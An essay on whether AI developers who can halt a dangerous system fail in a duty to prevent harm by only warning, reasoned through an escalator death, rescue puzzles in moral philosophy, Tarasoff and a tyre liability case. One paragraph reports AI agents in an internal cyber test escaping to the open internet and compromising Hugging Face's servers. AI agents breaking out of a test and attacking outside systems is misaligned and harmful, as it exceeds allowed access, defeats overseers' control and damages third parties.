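# When preventing harm requires halting a dangerous AI system rather than warning about it

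## Warning, halting and the duty to prevent harm

People who believe an activity is dangerous can warn others about it, and sometimes they can also stop it. Many of the people who now warn about artificial intelligence can do both, because they also build it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for an international capacity to control the pace of automated AI development. The duty to prevent harm requires people to take reasonable steps to keep a foreseeable harm from happening. The moral question is when someone who can both warn and stop fails in that duty by only warning.

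A death on an escalator shows the difference between warning and halting in a simpler setting. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey, a 40-year-old carpenter, fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station in Somerville. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. Two people pulled at him briefly and moved on. An employee of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

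Accounts conflict on when anyone called the emergency services. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that a passer-by called 911 after roughly 18 minutes, which brought transit staff. Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026), citing NBC Boston's review of the records, reports that nobody had yet called when the employee stopped the escalator. If the first account is right, the escalator kept running for several minutes after the call, until someone arrived who was willing to press the stop button.

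To warn is to tell others of a danger so that they can avoid it or act against it, as someone does by calling 911 or shouting to another rider. To halt is to stop or hold back a dangerous activity that one controls, as someone does by pressing the button. Control does not require ownership. As Perez points out, anyone present may stop an escalator in an emergency, and recognising the hazard takes no expertise. The two people who pulled at McCluskey were trying to help the victim, but they neither warned anyone nor stopped the escalator.

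Safety advice for escalators calls for both halting and warning. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) tells riders to press the emergency stop and call 911. The MBTA gave the same advice after McCluskey's death, telling riders in a statement quoted in The Nightly's *Escalator accident* to press the button, "then immediately call 911". It also ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons. In July 2026 the same escalator trapped a second person. This time the rider ahead hit the emergency stop, and the trapped rider injured a hand, according to the MBTA's explanation accompanying the video in WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. Two incidents cannot show that the campaign made the difference. If it did, it worked by getting somebody to press a button, and any warning likewise depends on what the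 people who hear it do next.

### Where an AI developer can halt

An AI developer has several chances to halt. The earliest is before pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model acquires its general abilities from large amounts of text and other data. A developer that halts here never creates the hazard, but it has to decide on little evidence because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Outsiders may see a new data centre or a large order for chips, but they cannot tell from either what the company intends to train or whether it has decided against a particular training run.

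In much of later training, the model attempts tasks and the training process reinforces the behaviour that scores well. Many models become good at writing software or using other programs this way. The developer can test the model between rounds and stop training if the results look bad. Here too, outsiders usually learn of a pause only if the company announces it or an employee reveals it.

The next chance to halt a system comes before internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Staff may want the model for writing code or running experiments, including experiments on its successor. A halt at this point keeps the model away from the company's own systems, and it is just as hard to see from outside. Outsiders may see the harm without knowing its source. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of cyber capabilities with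 reduced safeguards, about 1,200 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement) found a way to communicate with one another and reached the open internet. Some 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could defend its own servers, but without knowing the source it could not ask the right company to end the test.

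Outsiders can observe decisions about release more easily. If a developer withholds a model they were expecting, they notice. Newspapers reported, for example, that OpenAI had delayed GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the US government's request. If a developer withdraws a model after release, users find out when they lose access. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from everyone, because the government had barred foreign nationals from using them and the company could not sort its users by nationality. A developer can withdraw a model this way only while it runs the model on computers it controls. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, other people keep their copies.

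The halts that could prevent the most harm are therefore among the hardest for the public to check. People can hear a company's warning, but they often cannot know whether it has stopped training. Outsiders see little of the testing even for products already on the market. In a review of 30 deployed AI agents that Perez cites, the developers of 25 disclosed no internal safety results. A company may also halt only partially, for example by withholding a model from the public while employees keep using it. This removes the dangers that come from public access but leaves those that arise inside the company.

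### Rescuers and hazard creators

Peter Singer made the best-known philosophical case for a duty to rescue in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). He imagined walking past a shallow pond and seeing a child drowning. He argued that he ought to wade in, because muddying his clothes is trivial beside a child's death. He drew from this the general principle that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we morally ought to do it. He denied that the presence of other possible rescuers removes this duty.

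Under this principle, every rider at Davis station who understood what was happening acted wrongly, because pressing the button would have taken only a few seconds. The video cannot show how many did understand. The principle also gives a rough test for when a warning is enough. A passer-by who cannot swim does the right thing by shouting to a lifeguard, but a strong swimmer who is alone at the pond and just shouts and walks on has failed the drowning child.

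American law requires much less of a bystander. Abraham and Kendrick (2019), in *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty*, repeat a notorious illustration from a leading treatise, in which an expert swimmer with a boat and a rope at hand may sit on the dock, smoking, while a man drowns. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, generally imposes no legal duty to rescue a stranger, whether or not there is a moral one. It treats people differently when their own activity endangers others. A driver must take reasonable care to avoid hitting a pedestrian who steps into the road, but someone standing on the kerb, close enough to pull the pedestrian back, has no such legal duty.

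Courts often follow the Third Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the law, but they are not bound by it. Under section 7, people ordinarily owe reasonable care when their conduct "creates a risk of physical harm". Section 39 extends this duty to people whose earlier conduct, even if blameless at the time, created a continuing risk of a kind characteristic of that conduct. They must use reasonable care "to prevent or minimize the harm". For example, a driver whose car stalls in the middle of the road through no fault of her own must still take care to protect oncoming traffic.

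The Restatement's example for section 39 is a golfer, Arnold, who checks that the course is clear and hits his ball. Jack then appears from behind a tree, in the ball's path. Arnold owes Jack reasonable care, which Abraham and Kendrick take to mean yelling "Fore!". A shout is enough because Arnold can't stop the ball. A driver who has put someone in danger owes the same reasonable care but can still brake, so sounding the horn and driving on would hardly satisfy it.

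Abraham and Kendrick doubt that the two sections describe different duties. The driver and the golfer each begin by acting reasonably, then a potential victim appears, and each must respond. The Restatement's commentary concedes that section 7 might absorb section 39, but tries to distinguish them by saying that in section 39 cases the risky conduct has ceased while the risk continues. Abraham and Kendrick ask why that should matter. For an AI developer, whether the conduct has ceased has little bearing on whether a duty exists, but it greatly affects what the duty can require. A company that is still running a dangerous model can switch it off. A company that has published the weights is closer to the golfer, and may be able to do little more than warn people and help with defences.

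Philosophers distinguish between doing harm and allowing it. Under the Restatement's commentary, a driver who fails to brake has created a risk, even though failing to brake is an omission, because the person's entire conduct counts and that includes driving the car. Training and running an AI system can create a risk in the same way, so a developer could not show that it merely allowed harm by pointing out that failing to pause is an omission. Under the commentary, it also matters whether the same risk would have existed without the conduct, which is harder to determine if a rival would have built the same system.

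Abraham and Kendrick go further and argue that the moral gap between driver and bystander is small, because neither chose the pedestrian's mistake and either could prevent the injury by briefly interrupting their own affairs. Their argument may be a reason to expect more of bystanders, but it is no reason to expect less of drivers, so it does not help a developer. Both sections require a hazard creator to take reasonable care, which will sometimes mean a smaller precaution than halting.

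The MBTA was the hazard creator in the escalator case. It ran the machine and carried the passengers, and tort law places a duty of care on carriers towards the people they carry. Robert Cotton, an escalator consultant with four decades of experience, told NBC Boston that the authority had breached its duty, Infobae reports. This was one expert's opinion, given while the district attorney's investigation was still open, and not a court's finding. But Cotton criticized the operator, which was responsible for the machine whether or not any passenger pressed the stop button. An AI developer that controls its own system is in the operator's position and can also halt the system itself.

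### When a warning could take the place of a halt

What someone owes beyond a warning depends first on control, because nobody can have a duty to halt what they cannot stop. The person who notices a danger may not have that control. After a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond in 2012, California required refinery employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. AI companies divide authority in a similar way. A researcher who finds an alarming test result may be able only to report it, while the executives who read the report can stop the run. Governments may also have the power to order a stop. The duty depends next on who created the hazard, for the same reasons that distinguish the driver from the bystander. A company that created the danger owes more than an outside expert who noticed it.

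A halt must also be effective to prevent harm. Perez describes AI agents that operate across models, software tools and cloud services belonging to different companies, so stopping one part can leave others running. A halt also prevents less harm if a rival then produces the same hazard. A warning does more when it reaches someone who can stop what the speaker cannot.

Stopping a dangerous system can also cause harm. An escalator that stops abruptly can throw riders off their feet. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalators' stop buttons for fear of pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after a rider whose clothing had caught in an escalator was strangled. Cutting the power to a chemical plant at the wrong moment can release the gas that the operators are trying to contain, so they shut the plant down in a set order. Halting an AI system can deprive people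 of protection. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks, and they lost access along with everyone else in the June 2026 withdrawal. Such harms can justify a slower or narrower halt, but they justify not halting at all only if they are large compared with the harm that halting would prevent.

The time left matters because a warning has to reach people, convince them and leave them time to act. A company that discovers a problem months before release can warn, wait for a response and still halt. But if its system is already attacking someone's servers, the company has no time for that and should stop the system before warning people, just as the MBTA's instructions put the button before the telephone.

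The value of a warning also depends on whether the people who hear it can protect themselves. A wet-floor sign lets a pedestrian walk around the wet patch, but a sign would have done nothing for McCluskey once the steps had caught his shirt. The public is often similarly unable to protect itself from a dangerous AI system. People can decline to use a product, but they cannot avoid an attack on a hospital or a power grid that someone else's system makes possible. A warning helps them mainly by putting pressure on whoever can halt the system, which may be the company that issued the warning.

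Suppose an AI system has an expected harm of 100 units, calculated as the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. A warning would remove 20% of that harm, because some people would hear it in time and take precautions. Halting the system would remove 90% of whatever harm remains.

| What the developer does | Expected harm left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 |
| Warns only | 100 × 0.8 = 80 |
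| Halts only | 100 × 0.1 = 10 |
| Warns and halts | 100 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 8 |

The developer can both warn and halt. After it has warned, halting would still remove 72 of the 80 units of harm that remain. After it has halted, a warning would remove only 2 more, though that may be reason enough to give one. A warning would have to remove 90% of the harm by itself to do as well as a halt. The table leaves out any harm that halting itself causes, and a halt that caused more than 72 units would not be worth adding to the warning. If the halt would cause less than that, a developer that could do both but only warns needs some further reason to justify not halting.

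## A rescue puzzle: saving one child when two could be saved at the same cost

A developer that warns without halting may still leave people safer than one that keeps quiet. But if warning without halting is still wrong, it can seem to follow that the developer should have said nothing. The philosopher Joe Horton describes this difficulty using a simpler case in *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017). A building is about to collapse on two children. You can do nothing, save one child by letting the building crush your arms, or save both children by making the same sacrifice.

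### How the puzzle arises

Doing nothing seems permissible, because requiring people to give up both arms for strangers would be very demanding. But saving only one child seems wrong, because you would let the other die when saving both would require no greater sacrifice.

Saving only one child is wrong because you could have saved both at the same cost. Parfit (1996) gave an earlier example. Suppose you can either save a stranger's arm at great cost to yourself or do nothing. Saving the arm is admirable but not required. But if you could save both of the stranger's arms at that same cost, Parfit thought it would be wrong to save just one. McMahan (2018) explains in *Doing Good and Doing the Best* that this is wrong because you would be allowing a great harm that you could have prevented at no further cost to anyone.

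Suppose next that you dislike one of Horton's two children. You are willing to lose your arms for the other child, but you are not going to save both. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, sets out how Horton's argument then runs:

1. Doing nothing is permissible.
2. Saving just one of the children is wrong.
3. If one act is permissible and another is wrong, you ought to do the permissible act rather than the wrong one.
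4. So you ought to save neither child rather than save only one.

Horton treats the conclusion as equivalent to saying that if you are not going to save both children, you ought to save neither. Anyone who acted on that would let a child die whom they had been willing to save. McMahan gives an even uglier example, in which a racist can save a white person alone or together with a black person, but is willing to save only the white person. Either rescue would require the same great sacrifice from him. If the argument is sound, he must let both die. McMahan cannot believe that an innocent person should have to die because of the rescuer's attitudes.

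### Horton's solution and Pummer's

Horton gives up the claim that everyone in this position may do nothing. The loss of your arms excuses you from the rescue, but you can't use that excuse for not saving the second child if you are willing to lose your arms to save the first. So on his view, people who are unwilling to save either child may do nothing, but people who are willing to save one ought to save both. If they still refuse to save both, they ought at least to save one.

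Pummer objects to giving willingness so much weight, since it would be odd if people could escape a duty by being more selfish. Suppose you are willing to sacrifice your arms to save the children, but also willing to keep your arms and let the children die, and you end up keeping them. I face the same choice and also keep my arms, but I was never willing to sacrifice anything. Horton's view implies that you acted wrongly and I did not, although we both let the children die.

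Pummer solves the puzzle by rejecting the third step, the principle that you ought to choose a permissible act over a wrong one. He tests the principle on a case with two buttons. One saves a hundred children. The other saves the same hundred and also prevents another child from losing a foot. Pressing either button drops you into a pit of red-hot coals, where you die in agony. You are permitted to press neither. Pressing the first button is wrong, because the second would also have saved the foot without any greater sacrifice. The principle then implies that if you won't save the foot, you ought to let the hundred children die, which Pummer finds absurd.

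He proposes conditional permissions instead. An act that is wrong given all your options can still be permissible given that you won't take one of them. With that option set aside, you may do anything that was permissible from the start, and you may also do the best of what remains. So if you are not going to save both children, you may give up your arms to save one, or you may save neither. Saving only one is still wrong in the ordinary sense, because you could have saved both.

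McMahan suggests that saving one child is wrong but not impermissible, though he is not sure the idea is coherent. Pummer's version does not require us to say that an act is both wrong and allowed in the same sense.

Pummer later helped to find a problem with his own rule. In *Supererogation and Conditional Obligation*, Muñoz and Pummer adapt a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm in which you have promised to meet a friend for lunch. You can keep the promise, break it and stay at home, or break it and save a stranger's life but lose your legs. If you are not going to keep the promise, the rule requires you to save the stranger and lose your legs, because staying at home was never permissible and is not the best remaining option.

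They repair the rule by distinguishing two kinds of reason. A requiring reason, such as the chance to save a life, counts towards making an act obligatory. A justifying reason, such as the loss of your legs, counts towards making it permissible to do something else. An act is permissible if, compared with each alternative, its justifying reason can outweigh the alternative's requiring reason. For a conditional permission, you compare only the options you have not set aside. Keeping your legs justifies staying at home instead of saving the stranger, but it doesn't justify staying at home instead of keeping the promise. In Horton's case, the new rule gives the same answer as the old one.

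### Three options for an AI developer

A developer with a dangerous system can continue silently, continue and warn, or halt and say why. These options resemble saving nobody, saving one child and saving both. Halting and saying why also gives people the information a warning would have given, much as saving both children includes saving the first. With the illustrative figures used earlier, the three options leave 100, 80 and 8 units of expected harm.

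The comparison is weaker when it comes to what each party loses. Horton's rescuer loses the same two arms in either rescue, but a developer usually loses much more by halting than by warning, and may give up revenue or its lead over a rival. So whether warning alone is wrong depends on whether that extra loss justifies leaving another 72 units of harm in place. Sometimes an extra loss does excuse doing less. Muñoz and Pummer describe a collapsing building in which you can save one stranger and lose nothing, or save two and lose your legs. In that case it is permissible to save just one. A developer might be in a similar position if halting would ruin it and the danger were slight. It would have a much weaker excuse if a month's delay would prevent deaths. Its excuse is also weaker than a rescuer's because it created the danger.

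The sacrifice required to halt a system can also shrink. McMahan argues that the duty to save the second child begins once saving that child requires no further sacrifice, for instance because the rescuer has already lost their arms. Similarly, a developer whose training run has stopped for repairs has already suffered part of the loss from a halt, so it loses less by leaving the run off than it would have lost by interrupting it.

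The option of doing nothing fits the developer's situation worst, because Horton's bystander did not make the building collapse, whereas a developer that "does nothing" goes on running the system that endangers people. Muñoz and Pummer describe a closer case. Alice is safe, and Betty is about to die. If you press button A, Alice loses her legs. If you press button B, you and Alice both lose your legs, but Betty lives. You ought to press neither, because either button maims Alice without her consent. Muñoz and Pummer argue that even if you are going to press one of them, you don't have to choose B, since you would lose your legs.

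A developer that continues, with or without a warning, is like someone who presses one of the buttons, and halting is like pressing neither. But giving a warning is normally a far smaller sacrifice for a company than losing both legs is for a person, and it helps the people whom the company itself is endangering. The reason for treating button B as optional therefore doesn't apply, and a developer that is going to continue ought to warn.

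The argument for silence also fails at its first step, which requires doing nothing to be permissible. A developer that continues silently is acting wrongly, so it can't avoid wrongdoing by withholding a warning.

Horton's puzzle would arise again for someone who did not create the danger and would lose as much by warning as by halting the system. Suppose an engineer at a data centre had no part in building the model and would lose her career whether she published a warning or stopped the training run. Suppose also that this loss is great enough to excuse her from doing either. The table compares her with a developer that can warn at little loss to itself.

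| Who is choosing | Continue silently | Continue and warn | Halt and say why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, if the cost of halting does not excuse it | Wrong | Wrong, but owed if it will not halt | Required |
| Developer, if the cost of halting does excuse it | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |
| Engineer who would lose her career either way | Permissible | Wrong, but permissible if she will not halt | Permissible |

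For the engineer, "continue" here means letting the run go on. In all three cases, the fact that merely warning is wrong does not oblige anyone to keep quiet instead.

### "If you will not halt, warn"

The duty to warn if one will not halt is a conditional obligation that applies when one will not do what one ought to do first. Roderick Chisholm's *Contrary-to-Duty Imperatives and Deontic Logic* (1963) showed how hard such duties are to express in logic. In his example, a man ought to go and help his neighbours, and if he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them that, and in fact he does not go.

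These four statements seem consistent, but in the standard logic of obligation, the first two imply that he ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, and the last two imply that he ought not to. One way to avoid the contradiction is to treat the duty not to tell them as relative to his staying at home. It is then a duty about what to do if he fails to go, and he still has a duty to go.

Similarly, what a developer should say depends on what it does. If it halts the system, it should tell people so. If it does not, it should tell them that it has not and that the danger continues. Being honest about this does not amount to halting the system, just as the man's honesty does not amount to helping his neighbours.

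James Forrester's puzzle of the gentle murderer (1984) concerns a different mistake. Nobody should commit murder, but someone who is going to commit one ought to do it gently. Muñoz and Pummer point out that even if a man is going to commit murder, it can't follow that he must commit a gentle one, since he must not commit any. Similarly, suppose that a developer ought to warn if it will not halt. Even if it will not halt, it does not follow that it ought to continue and warn. If it has no adequate excuse for continuing, it ought to halt and say why.

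The two cases differ in that a developer can both warn people about a dangerous AI system and halt it, whereas a man can't both murder someone gently and refrain from murdering them. The developer therefore owes people a warning whether or not it halts the system. If it only warns them, it has done part of what it ought to do but still has to halt the system.

### Whether a predictable failure to halt changes the duty

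A developer might reply that there is little point in saying it ought to halt when everyone can see that it won't. Philosophers have debated this kind of reply using the case of Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith introduced in 1978. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and reviews it, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If she agrees but doesn't review it, the student will get no offer. She is able to review the paper, but if she agreed to, she would freely choose not to.

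Possibilists hold that she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course open to her. Actualists hold that she ought to decline, because the student would in fact do better if she declined.

Jackson and Pargetter defended the actualist answer in *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986). On their view, Procrastinate ought to say no, but he also ought to say yes and then write the review, and he can't do both. They replied, in a passage reproduced in Philosophy, et cetera's *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that he can still do everything he ought. He ought to say no because he would not write the review after saying yes. If he did say yes and write it, that reason would no longer hold. So even on their view, his predictable laziness leaves the duty to say yes and write in place, and adds a duty to say no for as long as he would not follow through.

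The closest parallel for a developer is a promise to halt if tests show that a system is dangerous. Suppose the best outcome is for the developer to make the promise and keep it. The next best is for it to refuse to promise, so that governments and customers prepare their own protections. The worst is for it to promise and then carry on, because people will have relied on a halt that never comes. If the developer would break the promise, an actualist would tell it not to make one and to warn people not to count on a halt, while a possibilist would tell it to make the promise and keep it. Neither would approve of promising and then carrying on.

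Once the danger has appeared and the developer can halt at once, the two views usually agree. Actualists compare what would happen if the developer halted now with what would happen if it took any of its other options. If halting would turn out best, they think the developer ought to halt, however confidently everyone predicts that it won't, because the prediction doesn't affect what would happen if it did. Actualists could disagree if the developer would restart the system the next day, since the halt might achieve little.

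Other people can reasonably plan around the prediction. Douglas Portmore, quoted in Philosophy, et cetera (2009), argues that even if we ought to advise Procrastinate to decline, it doesn't follow that he ought to decline. Similarly, a regulator that expects a company to carry on can insist on a warning without conceding that the company is entitled to do so.

A developer that calls its system dangerous and keeps running it may well insult the people it endangers, but its warning could still protect some of them. Someone might argue that carrying on in silence would be better, because the warning proves that the developer knew about the danger. Muñoz and Pummer give an example, which they credit to Horton, of how refusing one option can make a lesser one wrong. A guest who could wear a costume to a costume party but comes in ordinary clothes insults the host, so if he won't dress up, he should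 stay at home. In that case, though, nobody's safety depends on whether the guest comes. Pummer allows that a rescuer who saves only one of the two children may be showing disrespect to the other, but still thinks this is better than saving neither, because a child lives.

Critics can therefore call a developer's warning inadequate, or even insulting, without implying that silence would have been better. Judged by harm alone, silence would be better only if the warning caused more harm than it prevented, perhaps by making the risk look acceptable without changing what makes it wrongful. In the earlier figures, the warning removed 20 units of expected harm, so it would have to add more than 20 for silence to be better.

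## Two court rulings: a patient's threat and a tyre with a warning label

Courts have had to decide how much a warning matters when someone has been harmed, whether or not a warning was given. In a California case, a psychotherapist learned that a patient meant to kill a young woman. The therapist had not created the danger and had little power to stop it. In a Texas case, a manufacturer put a clear warning on a tyre that it could have made safer, and the courts required more of it than a warning.

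### A report that reached only the police

In the summer of 1969 Prosenjit Poddar was an outpatient at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley. He told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a girl when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but it was easy to work out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore decided that Poddar should go to a mental hospital for observation, and two psychiatrists agreed. Moore told two campus police officers and then wrote to their chief, asking for help in confining Poddar.

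Officers detained Poddar, but they thought he was rational and released him when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, asked the police to return the letter. He also told staff to destroy the copies and Moore's notes, and not to have Poddar committed. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. On 27 October, shortly after her return, Poddar went to her home and killed her.

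Her parents gave this account in their lawsuit, and the Supreme Court of California repeated it in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). A trial judge had dismissed the suit, so the justices had to decide whether the parents would have a claim if their account was true.

Moore had warned people who could stop Poddar. He could not commit Poddar himself, because the county had not authorised anyone at the hospital to start involuntary commitment. But the warning failed when the police let Poddar go, and Tarasoff still knew nothing about the threat.

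### From a duty to warn to a duty to protect

The court ruled on the case twice. In its 1974 opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *Tarasoff v. The Regents of the University of California*, it held that the therapists had a duty to warn Tarasoff or people likely to tell her, mainly because Poddar was their patient. But the court added that their "bungled attempt" to confine him might have increased the danger, because he broke off treatment after his encounter with the police, and treatment might have led him to give up his plan. Since the therapists had contributed to the danger, they had a duty to warn even if they had not been negligent, a rule similar to section 39 of the Third Restatement. The police could be liable for the same reason.

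After a rehearing, the court replaced this opinion in 1976. The new opinion held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim once they determine, or by the standards of their profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Depending on the case, they might have to warn the victim, notify the police or take other reasonable steps. The opinion no longer relied on the bungled attempt, and it cleared the police, who had no special relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff. In a later case, the Supreme Court of California again described warning as one of several ways to meet the duty.

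The change of wording matters because a therapist who gives a warning that plainly won't protect anyone might meet a duty to warn, but would not meet a duty to protect if they could reasonably do more.

Tarasoff's parents, however, still had to base their claim on the failure to warn their daughter. California law gave public employees immunity for decisions about whether to confine a mentally ill person, so the parents could not sue over the failure to commit Poddar. But the therapists knew that Poddar was free and dangerous, and the court held that failing to warn Tarasoff in those circumstances would breach their duty, whatever efforts they had made to confine him.

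The court explained the immunity as protection for therapists making a delicate decision. It did not find that warning Tarasoff would have been enough if the therapists could have had Poddar confined, so the immunity does not imply that people who can halt a danger need only warn of it.

Moore argued that he had to obey Powelson once Powelson had overruled him. The parents replied that his duty to people in danger came first. The court left this undecided because it did not know exactly what Powelson had ordered or what authority he had over Moore's patients. It also called a duty to prevail over one's superior "rather onerous". An AI researcher whose managers reject a recommendation to stop a training run is in a similar position. The ruling does not make clear whom the researcher should warn next, but it suggests that the researcher's duty may not end when a superior rejects the report.

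### How certain the danger must be

The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies told the court that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The court replied that the therapists in this case had predicted that Poddar would kill. It accepted that therapists would sometimes give unnecessary warnings and called this "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that might be saved.

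The same court had recently required proof beyond a reasonable doubt before the state could commit someone as a mentally disordered sex offender. It saw no conflict, because a warning does not take away a patient's liberty as confinement does. Evidence of danger can therefore be too weak to justify confining someone but strong enough to require a warning. An AI developer could similarly argue for warning before it has enough evidence to halt. But postponing a release does not lock anybody up, so the developer should need less evidence to postpone than a court needs to confine a patient.

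Justice Mosk agreed that the suit could go ahead, but only because the therapists had predicted the killing. He objected to holding therapists liable for dangers they should have predicted but did not, and he doubted that these therapists should have been required to do more than notify the police.

Justice Clark dissented, arguing that a duty to warn would increase violence because dangerous people would avoid treatment or hide their thoughts from therapists, and those whose therapists exposed them would lose the trust that treatment depends on. He thought therapists afraid of being sued would also commit harmless patients. He cited a group of 989 people whom psychiatrists had judged too dangerous for ordinary mental hospitals, but who were transferred to them after a court decision. Over the next year, only seven did or threatened anything dangerous enough to require sending them back.

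The majority thought the prediction that patients would avoid treatment was speculative. It noted that an earlier ruling against complete confidentiality did not appear to have harmed psychotherapy in California. Neither side had direct evidence of what the new duty would do. If Clark was right, a duty to act on bad news would discourage people from looking for it. AI developers might similarly run fewer tests if every alarming result obliged them to warn or halt, unless the tests were also mandatory.

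### When a warning protects the therapist from liability

California's legislature later limited the duty. Under section 43.92 of the Civil Code, as it stood in Justia's *2011 California Code* (2011), a therapist could be liable only if the patient had communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist could then avoid liability by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and a law enforcement agency about the threat. Moore's report to the police would not have been enough on its own.

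According to the summary of existing law in the California Legislature's *AB 733* (2006), therapists before 2007 "discharged" the duty by communicating the threat in this way. A court could have read this to mean that communicating the threat was the only way to discharge it, so a therapist who got a patient safely into hospital but told nobody might still have been liable. The bill instead gave immunity to therapists who communicate the threat, which fits better with the idea that there are other ways to protect a victim.

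In 2012 the legislature renamed the "duty to warn and protect" a "duty to protect" and stated in the section itself, reproduced in Justia's *2022 California Code* (2022), that it was changing only the name. So although the duty is to protect, a therapist who warns both the victim and the police has a defence against being sued for not doing more. That is a reasonable compromise for therapists, who can't control their patients and need to know what the law expects of them. A company that can switch off its own system has a much weaker claim to the same defence.

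### A tyre that exploded despite its label

Roberto Martinez had just taken a 16-inch tyre off a wheel, so he assumed that a new 16-inch tyre would fit, but the rim measured 16.5 inches. The new tyre exploded as he leaned over to inflate it. He suffered permanent brain damage, according to FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability*.

The manufacturer, Uniroyal Goodrich, had put a prominent label on the tyre with a picture of an explosion throwing a worker into the air. According to the Texas Supreme Court's opinion in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), the label warned against mounting a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim and against leaning over a tyre while inflating it, and it listed safety equipment to use. Martinez followed none of these instructions. However, there was no evidence that his employer had given him a safety cage or an extension hose, and witnesses disagreed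 about whether the shop's mounting machine could have held the tyre.

The explosion began in the bead, a hoop of rubber-covered steel wire that holds the tyre to the rim. The wire does not stretch, so a 16-inch bead can't settle into place on a 16.5-inch rim. If the mechanic keeps adding air, the bead eventually breaks. Goodrich had used a "tape" bead, made of several parallel wires wound in layers and joined at a splice, where it tended to break. The alternative was a single-strand bead, made of one thicker wire wound by a computer-controlled process. Goodrich's expert testified that on the wrong rim a tape bead may break at 60 pounds per square inch, but a single-strand bead would hold until at least 130.

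The weakness had been known since at least 1955, when Firestone described it in a patent application. In 1976 one of the companies that later merged to form Goodrich prepared a test of a 16-inch tyre exploding on the larger rim, with the stated purpose of producing evidence for lawsuits over broken beads. Goodrich's competitors began using single-strand beads in 1977, and by 1982 one had put them in the same type of tyre as Martinez's. Goodrich adopted them for another type in 1991, a year after it made his tyre.

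Martinez and his family argued that Goodrich should have used the better bead, not that the warning was inadequate. At the oral argument, transcribed in the Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal v. Martinez* (1996), their lawyer called it "a nice warning" but pointed out that it didn't help a mechanic tell a 16-inch rim from a 16.5-inch one. A jury sided with the family and awarded $5.5 million in actual damages. It also awarded punitive damages, which an appeals court struck out for lack of evidence of gross negligence.

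Goodrich argued that the tyre could not be defective, because anyone who followed the warning would have been safe. A judge asked Goodrich's lawyer whether a good warning would defeat a claim however dangerous the design was. The lawyer limited his argument to cases of misuse. The court rejected the argument by five votes to four and upheld the award. It held that a jury could take the warning into account but could still find the tyre defective because Goodrich had not used a safer design.

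### Two rules about warnings and design

Goodrich relied on comment j to section 402A of the Second Restatement of Torts (1965), which lets sellers who give a warning assume that people will read and follow it. A product that is safe when they do is not defective under that comment. The American Law Institute rejected this approach in the Third Restatement's volume on products liability (1998). If a safer design is reasonable, comment l to section 2 of that volume requires it rather than a warning that would leave "a significant residuum" of risk.

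| Situation | Comment j (1965) | Comment l (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| A reasonable safer design exists, and a warning would leave significant risk | The warning is enough if following it makes the product safe | The seller must adopt the safer design |
| No reasonable safer design exists | The warning is enough if following it makes the product safe | An adequate warning is normally enough |

The reasons for comment l are that a warning may not reach a product's users, or they may be distracted or have little motivation to follow it. In the Restatement's illustration, a worker loses his balance while jumping onto a moving rubbish lorry and his foot goes into the compactor. A sign telling him to keep his feet away could not have stopped him from slipping, but a guard might have protected him. A Goodrich engineer agreed at the trial that people may miss a warning but always encounter the design.

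A Jotwell review of an article by two of the Third Restatement's main drafters contains a related argument. A redesign depends entirely on the manufacturer, which is better placed than users to assess the risks, while a warning depends on how users respond. Too much information can lead them to make worse choices. Martinez had the label in front of him, but the victims of an attack made with an AI system may never see the warnings given to its users.

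Silverglate, in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts*, describes the dispute as a tension between the need for safe products and people's responsibility to follow warnings. Much of this dispute remains even without comment j. Justice Hecht, dissenting in Martinez's case, agreed that comment j was wrong and that comment l was about right. But he argued that comment l requires a redesign only when the warning leaves a significant risk, and he thought the tyre's warning hadn't left one. Only one other person had ever claimed an injury from putting a labelled tyre on the wrong rim. The better bead would have reduced the risk of an explosion but not eliminated it. Martinez could have avoided the injury by not leaning over the tyre, and he admitted he knew this.

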